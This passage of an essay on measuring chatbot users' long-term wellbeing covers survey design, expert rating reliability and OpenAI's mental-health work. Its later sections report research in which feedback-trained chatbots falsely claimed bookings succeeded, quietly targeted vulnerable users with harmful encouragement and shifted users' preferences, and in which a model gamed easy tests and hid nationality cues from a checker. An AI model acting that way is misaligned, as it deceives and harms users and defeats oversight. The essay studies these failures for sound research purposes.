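The trials so far are too small to find effects that small. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied 183 people in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Even if that many people were split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups would have to be at least 0.41 SD for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so OpenAI could easily survey enough people to detect a difference of 0.02 SD. It would need roughly half as many if it surveyed people before and after the trial and adjusted for their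 first score, assuming the two scores have a correlation of 0.7.

A developer that uses many questionnaires will sometimes find differences that aren't there. With four unrelated outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The developer can avoid this by choosing its main outcome in advance or by requiring stronger evidence when it tests several.

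Even with samples this large, a developer couldn't use reported wellbeing to score single responses in training, because the effect of one reply would usually be far below 0.01 SD. Reported wellbeing can still help a company decide which model to release.

Averages are also poor at detecting rare harm. After it released GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate would be 560,000 people. Suppose a new model doubled that share and lowered each additional affected person's wellbeing score by 2 SD. The average would fall by 0.0014 SD, and the company would need about 8 million answers per version to detect the drop. If the company could reliably identify the cases, it would need to check only about 34,000 users per version. The survey might do even worse than this calculation suggests, because people in a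 manic episode may report that they feel wonderful.

### Quicker tests and whether they predict wellbeing

Waiting a month to compare two models is slow for a company that updates its chatbot often. Anderson and colleagues propose benchmarks of long simulated conversations, which would test whether a model entrenches a false belief or deepens a user's reliance on it. A developer could run these on every update in a few hours. But because the benchmarks measure only the model's behavior, researchers would still need to show that people are better off with the models that score well.

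Phang and colleagues took a small step towards this by comparing their automated checks of conversations with survey answers from about 400 people who spoke mainly English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often expressed affection for it and sought its support. This suggests that the checks detect something users would recognise. But the survey answers used were opinions about ChatGPT, not measures of how people were doing weeks later, and affection for a chatbot could accompany either a good or a bad outcome.

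Validating a benchmark would take the same kind of repeated trials as validating a surrogate. The developer would have to check whether the models that scored better also left people less lonely or better able to manage their lives after a month or more, with thousands of people in each comparison.

### When the same answer means something different

People get used to changes in their lives. Suppose a chatbot helps someone pay off a debt, and their life satisfaction rises by 3 points but falls back by 2 over the next six months. They are still free of debt and would hate to return to it, but a survey at that point would miss most of the benefit. Adaptation can also hide harm, since someone who gradually stops seeing friends may get used to that too. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Diener and colleagues as evidence that short-term gains may not last. Diener and colleagues also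 argue that adaptation differs from person to person and is often incomplete, so a survey after several months can still detect some effects. Surveying people at several points would show whether a gain had faded or had never happened.

People's standards can also change. A user might rate their friendships at 7 out of 10, then learn from a chatbot that good friends can disagree openly, and rate the same friendships at 5. Researchers who study quality of life call this response shift. The lower score reflects a higher standard, but it looks the same as a decline in the friendships. One remedy is to ask the user, at the end, how they would now rate their friendships as they were at the start. If they answer 4, their friendships have improved from 4 to 5 by their new standard. But this depends on memory, and people who have worked to change may remember the past as worse than it was. Answers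 to questions about concrete facts, such as how many friends someone has spoken to this month, depend less on the person's standards.

Comparing two randomly assigned groups cancels out the effects of adaptation and changing standards when they are the same in both groups, but not when one version of the chatbot causes them. A version that encourages people to expect more from their relationships could therefore get lower wellbeing scores than one that encourages them to settle for less, even if the first version's users went on to have better relationships.

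The order of questions also matters. In a 1988 experiment, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the question about life came first, but strongly correlated when the question about dates did. Apparently the students who had just thought about dating used it to judge their lives as a whole. Later studies have often found weaker effects, but even a weak effect matters to a developer looking for a difference of 0.05 SD. The developer should ask about life in general before mentioning the chatbot, and keep the order the same for everyone. If it changed the questionnaire between two models' releases, it couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from the model or the questions.

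### The privacy objection

One objection to measuring long-term outcomes is that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and answers about loneliness or dependence are among the most sensitive information a company could hold. Anderson and colleagues propose that collection be opt-in and minimal. They also reply that the present alternative has drawbacks, because companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

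A company that only wants to compare two models can collect very little data. It needs to know which model each volunteer used and how they answered, but not their name or anything they said to the chatbot. A random code could link each person's first survey to their last. To detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the models, the company would need about 78,000 completed surveys, or roughly one for every 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

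A company that wants to know which conversations caused the difference needs much more data. OpenAI's study of ordinary users limited what researchers saw by using automated checks to label conversations by category, such as whether the user had sought support. The checks stored only the labels, and no researcher read the text. But OpenAI linked the labels and survey answers to internal user identifiers, so it still had a record of which accounts showed signs of loneliness. Companies already collect engagement data, but that doesn't settle whether they should hold records like these, which they could also use to promote a companion chatbot to the people most likely to become attached to it.

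A company can make the survey opt-in and still compare versions of the chatbot fairly if it waits until people have volunteered and then assigns them a version at random. Phang and colleagues hold that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. But the results would apply most directly to the kind of people who volunteer. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night and believes it has uncovered a plot may be unlikely to join a study run by the company that made it.

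## Should experts judge instead of users?

A psychiatrist who reads a conversation can recognise a delusion the same day, even if the user would never complain about the chatbot that encouraged it. But no company can pay psychiatrists to read millions of conversations, so a small number of expert judgments must cover a very large number of replies.

### From a physician's criteria to a score

OpenAI used expert criteria in HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI generated some conversations with software, got others from people trying to make models fail, and then selected for difficulty.

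The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, such as a fact the reply should include or jargon it should avoid. The model under test answers the user's last message, and a second model, GPT-4.1, grades the answer against the criteria for that conversation, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). OpenAI can then score new models without asking the physicians again.

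This only works if the grader applies the criteria as a physician would, so OpenAI had physicians mark a set of replies too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 score of 0.709 for the grader, GPT-4.1, measured against the physicians' marks. Macro F1 averages how well the grader identifies criteria that a reply met and criteria it missed, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

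The physicians didn't agree very well, however. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of their judgments, usually two per case, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking "met" at random that often would agree 65% of the time ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2$). The physicians agreed 77.5% of the time, which is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

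A high average can also hide dangerous failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that leading models doubled their HealthBench scores within a year, but performance fell by a third in the worst cases. Models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

### What clinicians changed in ChatGPT

OpenAI took a similar approach to mental health. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had worked on the project in recent months. Some wrote ideal answers, while others rated models' responses or gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and had outside experts review them. It used these guides to train and test the model. The resulting update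 to GPT-5 went live on 3 October 2025, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Responses that passed an automated test, earlier GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in faulty responses in live use, compared with earlier GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer (677 responses) | 27% → 92% | 65% |
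| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (630) | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% fewer (507) | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

Clinicians found less improvement than the automated test did. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate in the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. Clinicians found only a 39% drop, even though they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model that outside testers had found worse than GPT-5. The two tests may have used different conversations. Clinicians may also have objected to things the taxonomies left out, in which case a model trained on the taxonomies would score better with the automated grader than with a psychiatrist.

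Clinicians reached the same verdict on a response 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. One can't tell how much of that agreement is due to chance without knowing what share of responses they approved overall.

Outsiders can check HealthBench more easily than OpenAI's mental-health evaluations. Borgohain and Mariathas could analyse the physicians' judgments in HealthBench because OpenAI had released them, but OpenAI describes its mental-health evaluations as internal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report outside tests that support OpenAI's claim of improvement, except that the MIT lab found GPT-5 still poor at handling feelings of addiction to chatbots. OpenAI's automated test for emotional reliance gives a score of 97%, but the lab may have tested an earlier version of GPT-5. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) announces new evaluations that simulate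 extended conversations, where an outside psychiatrist had found GPT-5 weakest.

### What experts notice and users don't

One of OpenAI's examples shows why it asked clinicians. A frightened user writes that aircraft are following him and stealing his thoughts. The updated model takes his fear seriously, tells him that no aircraft can do this, offers exercises to calm him and suggests people he could talk to. He might well have preferred a reply that shared his alarm, and might still prefer it a month later.

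Users may also have no opinion about a change that matters. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so a company that relied on ratings would have had no reason to add them.

The other advantage is speed, because OpenAI can test a model on 1,000 difficult conversations before releasing it. But experts who judge advice immediately are predicting how it will turn out, and they aren't always good at predicting. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

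### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Jafari and colleagues tested how much experts agree when rating chatbot replies. They had four models, including GPT-5, answer invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then separately rated all 360 replies on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 40% is poor agreement.

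The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and least about ADHD. Interviews suggested that the disagreement reflected different priorities, not just carelessness. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. The third emphasised cultural context and wanted the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 for "boundaries". When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the third nearly always gave a 2.

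A company can get steadier scores by averaging more experts. If one expert's ratings have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ experts has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With the study's overall figure of $r = 0.269$, averaging the ratings of three experts gives a reliability of 0.53, and averaging those of eleven gives 0.80. For boundaries, where $r$ was 0.087, reaching 0.80 would take 42 experts. Averaging has helped in practice. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had eight to ten experts rate each transcript of simulated counselling in Japanese. On four of five measures, a single expert's ratings had a reliability between 0.20 and 0.26, while the averaged ratings had a reliability of roughly 0.8.

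Averaging experts' scores doesn't resolve their disagreements. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 because it recommends professional help, and another gives it a 2 because it never says it is an AI, the average is 3, the same score as a reply both consider mediocre. Jafari and colleagues argue that a model trained on such averages learns a standard that no clinician holds.

Their study shows that experts can disagree this much, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how often they do. The reliability figure also counts it as disagreement when one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than another. If both still rate one model above another, a developer can use their ratings to choose between the models. On HealthBench, physicians' general strictness or leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Perhaps a rater's personal philosophy affects a yes-or-no answer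 about one criterion less than a score for "boundaries" on a five-point scale.

Experts can disagree even when they are asked specific questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed well on whether a chatbot's emotional support soothed the user (0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) or helped them see the problem differently (0.69). They agreed much less on whether it endorsed the user's view (0.40), the question closest to sycophancy.

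A grader model adds errors of its own. The experts who read the Japanese transcripts criticised shallow emotional reflection, while the model graders often rewarded a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick planning. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that four judge models gave different scores even where they ranked chatbots similarly, and that their safety ratings were less reliable than their ratings of cognitive qualities. Such graders are therefore more useful for checking whether a new model is safer than the old one than for checking whether it is safe enough.

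Experts also judge conversations without knowing the user. The strictest psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues that nobody rating a reply knows how isolated the user is, whom they might consult or what they will do next. Borgohain and Mariathas found some support for this. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better information about the patient might help physicians agree, but it wouldn't resolve most disputes, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

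### A council without a veto

The company chooses the experts and decides what to do with their advice. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) announced a group that would advise the company and help define healthy use of AI. OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". Some members had already advised OpenAI on which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reported that the council had eight members at its launch in October 2025, including experts from Stanford and Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six members, none from either university.

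The council's limited power became clear over "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica. Its members unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's age-estimation system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million weekly users under 18, so as many as 12 million of them could have been exposed to erotica.

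In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely but said it was still coming. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. The council may have influenced the delay, but it had no power to stop the launch. The testers who thought the sycophantic version of GPT-4o seemed off in April 2025 had no power to stop its release either.

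Altman had announced the erotica plan within hours of the council's introduction. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also quotes him as writing that the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". He suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. A company's commercial reason for opposing paternalism doesn't answer the objection that clinicians shouldn't decide what adults may ask a chatbot for.

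### An opt-in coach

Anderson and colleagues try to answer this objection by letting users choose how much guidance they get. In their proposed wellbeing mode, a user picks one of three roles for the chatbot. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters.

Suppose a woman wants to tell her brother that she won't come to his wedding. The concierge writes the message. The collaborator asks what she hopes the message will achieve, then helps her draft it. The coach reminds her that last week she said she wanted to repair the relationship, and asks whether this message will help. She can still get the message by saying she has changed her mind or by switching to the concierge.

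When the coach disagrees, it would have to give a short reason based on the user's own goals or the evidence. It would also look for warning signs across a whole conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or lost sleep. It would first slow the exchange and point out the pattern, and only later make stronger suggestions, such as seeking outside help. Anderson and colleagues also want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for, so that auditors can check the chatbot's behaviour against that claim.

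Some critics argue that training on preferences is the right default because it produces chatbots that most people find easy to use, while a chatbot that puts wellbeing first might lecture them. Anderson and colleagues reply that they would keep that default and offer a coach as an alternative. People who don't want a coach could then avoid one, but the man who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts is unlikely to choose one, so he would still be talking to the default model. OpenAI's clinicians helped change the default model, which could help him, though he had no say in the change.

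Another objection is that any measure of wellbeing imposes somebody's values. Anderson and colleagues accept this danger and rely on users being able to choose a role, see the reasons for a challenge and overrule it. They admit that labels and default settings can still steer people, and want providers to audit those too. But their proposal includes constraints against harming other people. If the woman wanted to humiliate her brother, the chatbot might resist for his sake. Her choice of role couldn't justify that, so the justification would have to be that he matters too, a moral claim that most people accept.

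Critics also suggest changing only the product, with features such as break reminders or better instructions, because that is faster than retraining a model. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting such features. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is consistent with this, since it tried new instructions first and withdrew the model a day later, but one day was too short for a fair test. Training has its own risk, because behaviour rewarded in one setting can spread to others, as ChatGPT's goblin metaphors did. A model rewarded for challenging people as a coach might become argumentative as a concierge, so a developer would have to test all three roles after changing one.

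### Whose idea of a good life?

Even a coach that someone has chosen needs some idea of what would be good for them. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that developers should aim to support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. The team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They group theories of wellbeing into four families, which can lead to different advice. Take a nurse who is deciding whether to give up her job to care for her father:

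- Hedonic theories ask which choice would make her happier.
- Desire theories ask what she wants, including what she would want if she were better informed.
- Objective-list theories count things such as close relationships and accomplishment as good for her, whether or not she enjoys them.
- Perfectionist theories ask which choice would develop virtues such as compassion and courage.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale lets the nurse decide how much each part of life matters, while a clinician's rubric would bring in the clinician's view. Laukkonen and colleagues would let people and communities decide what a chatbot should aim for, rather than have developers pick one theory. They would also distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that someone else sets for them. A user could ask for a system that simply follows instructions, or one that holds them to their long-term plans.

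By this standard, some of OpenAI's safeguards are paternalistic. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said it would route conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Many people would accept that in an emergency, but it is harder to justify rerouting someone who is merely sad and has chosen a particular model for its manner.

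Laukkonen and colleagues favour spreading oversight among different communities, which would adapt models to their own values. They describe a project in which about 1,000 people helped draft principles for an Anthropic model. The resulting model was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on standard benchmarks. OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec where respondents disagreed with it. But it rejected some proposals as too risky, including one to allow erotica. OpenAI made the decision itself both when it refused erotica that members of the public had proposed and when it planned to offer erotica despite its own experts' objections.

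Giving communities control doesn't prevent paternalism, because a community can be paternalistic toward its own members. If a strict religious community adapts a chatbot to its values, a member who is thinking of leaving may get advice designed to keep them there. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest anchoring models to values that allow for liberty and disagreement. They acknowledge that some cultures reject those values and that no one can align a chatbot from a neutral position.

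### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to withdraw GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman promised to keep the old model for paying customers and to watch how many people used it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and the protests resumed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some people set up their own copies through OpenAI's service for software developers. Users complained that the newer GPT-5.2 was cold, partly because it had more safeguards to detect possible health concerns and discourage close relationships with the chatbot.

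Some people thought the protests confirmed that OpenAI was right to act. GPT-4o had a record of flattering people, and a user who writes that only GPT-4o made them feel loved may have become dependent on it. People who are attached to something harmful often resist losing it, so their objections don't show that it was good for them. Kirk and colleagues' trial found that people can want a warm chatbot more without becoming healthier.

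The users' case is that they knew what helped them and OpenAI took it away. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help people who are socially ostracised or neurodivergent to practise social skills. She also said some users would grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing a support system. On this view, a company that encouraged the attachment owed people more than two or three weeks' notice. Treating every complaint as a symptom is also too easy, because no user could then give evidence that the company was wrong.

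The number of people affected doesn't show which of these readings is right. OpenAI said that 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated was about 100,000 people. But only paying customers had been promised access, so the share was presumably higher among people who could choose it. Altman had also said that usage would help determine when the model was retired, so the retirement wasn't purely a health measure. And OpenAI had tried to give these users some of what they wanted by adding a "friendly" style and controls for warmth to its newer models.

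OpenAI could have found out more by withdrawing GPT-4o in stages. It could have removed the model from a random half of those 100,000 people and surveyed everyone three months later. If 5% of each half had answered, the survey could have reliably detected an average difference in wellbeing of about 0.08 standard deviations. Because gains and losses could cancel out in the average, OpenAI would also have needed to ask in advance who was lonely, and compare lonely people in the two halves separately.

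## Are long-term signals harder to game?

If a chatbot tells a user their flight is booked when the booking has failed, the user may give it a thumbs-up at the time, but not a week later, after finding out at the airport. Delay makes this kind of gaming harder because the user learns the truth before giving a score. But delay can also make gaming easier. If the user talks to the chatbot every day until a survey arrives weeks later, the chatbot has all that time to affect what they believe, what they expect from life and how attached they are to the chatbot. Whether a late signal is harder to game therefore depends on what the chatbot can influence before the user gives a score.

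### False claims and missing information

The booking example comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from its users instead of paid raters. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already behaved safely in most of their tests, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like those with the best feedback and fewer like those with the worst.

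| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Apparent success, since they couldn't see the error | Claim it had made the booking, or talk the user out of booking |
| Discussing a harmful urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
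| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when the team trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

A survey a week later would catch the false booking, but the other trick is harder to catch. When the team used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. Someone who stays home because of that question never learns that the booking tool was broken, and might even thank the chatbot a month later. Waiting gives users time to discover false claims, but not to see what the chatbot left out. The customer who bought the more expensive dishwasher in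 Liang and colleagues' simulated shop had the same problem.

The smoking example has a different weakness. The simulated users gave some of their feedback after they had acted, and they still rewarded harm because they had enjoyed themselves. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but a real survey a month after someone's first cigarette would also be decades too early to measure most of the damage.

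### A few users who reward harm

Most people would presumably object if a chatbot encouraged them to use drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The background information described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

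An invented example shows why a chatbot learns to pick out such a small group during training. Suppose susceptible users score encouragement at 1.0 and sensible advice at 0.3, while everyone else scores encouragement at 0.2 and sensible advice at 0.8.

| What the chatbot does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.216 |
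| Encourages only the susceptible users | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.804 |

Targeting susceptible users raises the average score by only 0.014, which a company could easily overlook in an A/B test. But in every conversation with one of these users, encouragement scores 0.7 higher than sensible advice, and training responds to that difference.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of it in some runs, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. A language model used as a judge could detect open encouragement of drug use, but only in replies to the kind of prompts used in training, which outsiders normally don't have.

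A later survey would help only if the susceptible users came to regret what they had done. As with other rare harms, the harm to these users would barely change average wellbeing.

Judgments from outside raters, including experts, are harder to game than user surveys in one respect, even though clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. After a month of conversations, a chatbot with memory may have a lot of information about the user who will answer the survey.

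The experiment had no real users, and it is unknown how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. The experiment also can't show what a chatbot would learn from a reward that arrives after a month. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and did not clearly increase harm compared with one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve.

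### When the chatbot changes the person who answers

Training usually assumes that people's preferences stay the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. In their mathematical model, an AI's actions can change a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

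In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores this at −100 at first, but seeing one makes him a believer, and from then on he scores it at +100. The table shows the total score for three days of conspiracy theories, where a day without any scores 0.

| Who judges the three days | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
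| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob at the end, looking back | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

In a delayed survey, Bob gives his opinion only at the end. Carroll and colleagues write that this gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence him, because his earlier opinions no longer count. The AI gains from converting him if it has at least one day when he judges in retrospect, compared with at least three when he judges each day as it comes.

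Reported wellbeing has the same weakness. In another example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. If the assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, it may get more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. The assistant may have done this without lying, in which case a later survey would have no lie to expose.

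Rewarding a system over a longer period helps with some problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins clicks now but loses trust later, so the system has an incentive to avoid it. But a longer period also allows influence that takes many steps, and gives the system more time to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of period removes every incentive to influence people.

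Using the person's original preferences isn't safe either. If a user starts therapy with unhealthy habits of thought and approves of them, a chatbot trained on those preferences might reinforce habits the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment should count, and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious ones accepts an AI's behaviour only if every version of the person prefers it to having no AI at all, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

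A developer also can't tell from the scores which changes are legitimate. If the AI had offered Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, his scores could have been the same, and most people would agree with the later Bob. A developer that wants a chatbot to help people grow has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable before it can interpret the survey.

### Explaining away a bad result

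Liang and colleagues show raters simulated outcomes, which protects against false promises because the chatbot can't influence the facts in them. A survey of someone who still uses the chatbot lacks that protection. Suppose the chatbot advises a woman to confront her sister, and the conversation ends in shouting. When she tells the chatbot, it replies that her sister's anger proves the confrontation was overdue. Three weeks later, she rates the advice five out of five. The outcome was real, but her interpretation of it came from the chatbot. In Liang and colleagues' trial with shoppers, the chatbot had no chance to comment on the outcome.

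A chatbot could also affect the answer without discussing the advice. It could teach a lonely user to expect less from friendship. A user who has grown attached to it may rate it generously out of loyalty or fear that the company will withdraw it.

A company could also ask about concrete facts, such as whether the two sisters are speaking or whether the landlord returned the deposit, before asking what the user thought of the advice. It could have someone other than the chatbot send the survey and explain what it is for. Both steps would reduce the chatbot's influence on the answers, though the company still wouldn't know whether the woman should have confronted her sister.

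### Approval in advance instead of results

Some researchers think that rewarding an AI for its long-run results is a mistake. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training each action on its own score, with no credit for anything that happens later. An overseer provides part of that score by predicting how useful the action will be in future. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because only the overseer's prediction takes later effects into account.

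Let $r_i$ be the immediate reward for action $i$ and $a_i$ the overseer's approval of it. The two methods then score an action as follows:

$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

As before, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose a chatbot can either tell a user that their friends don't understand them or encourage the user to call one of those friends. The scores in this example are invented.

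| Reply in week one | Overseer's score | Survey a month later | Ordinary training ($\gamma = 1$) | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your friends don't understand you" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| "Why not ring one of them?" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The first reply isolates the user, who comes to depend on the chatbot and gives it a glowing review. Ordinary training reinforces that reply because it led to the review. MONA doesn't, even though the overseer is unaware that isolating users could raise the chatbot's survey score. This is the main reason Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight to observed results. A plan that takes weeks can do harm that nobody notices, and if the result is good, ordinary training reinforces every step. MONA reinforces a harmful plan only if each step looks good to the overseer.

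The team tested this in two tasks using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs passed them but did badly on better tests the team held back. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The team had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The system that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this, but training with MONA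 prevented it.

In a further test, which is especially relevant to delayed surveys, the team gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval score instead of judging the summary itself. Training still scored each summary separately, but the hidden hints came back because summaries with hints led to better results. A value model that learns from how a chatbot's past conversations ended could have the same problem. If isolated users tend to give high survey scores, the value model may learn to reward replies that isolate them.

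### What MONA gives up

A chatbot trained this way can't learn that its overseers are wrong. If clinicians approve of a kind of advice that usually backfires, it will keep giving that advice, because the results never affect its reward. It also can't discover good advice that no expert would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a move that the program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later realised it was brilliant, so an overseer scoring it in advance would probably have marked it down.

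Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval score, from safest to least safe, so developers can choose a compromise. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. In the least safe, the overseer lets the whole plan play out in the real world and scores the result, which is ordinary training. A developer could teach its overseers what independent studies have found about good advice. But the more closely their scores follow the results of the chatbot's own conversations, the less protection MONA provides.

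MONA also doesn't address flattery within a single reply, because training will still reward a flattering answer if the overseer likes it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they would improve monitoring first. They also object to Liang and colleagues' approach of showing raters the outcome, which can address flattery in one reply but may reward harmful plans carried out over several replies.

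The two methods address different problems, since a chatbot can make a false claim about a television in one reply but needs weeks to make someone dependent. There is little evidence about how well either method works for personal advice. MONA's experiments used two-step tasks and a simple game on a grid, so they don't show that a real chatbot would learn to make users dependent if its reward came from a monthly survey. They do give developers a reason to be cautious about training on whole months of conversation. The original InstructGPT method scored one answer at a time, which gave a model little incentive to influence a user's later ratings.

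### Exploiting a predictor of survey answers

Few people answer surveys, so a company would probably train a model to predict the answers and use its predictions as the reward. The chatbot could then raise its reward by finding replies that the predictor overrates, without influencing any users. This happened at Meta, where a chatbot trained on predicted heart reactions said goodbye more often.

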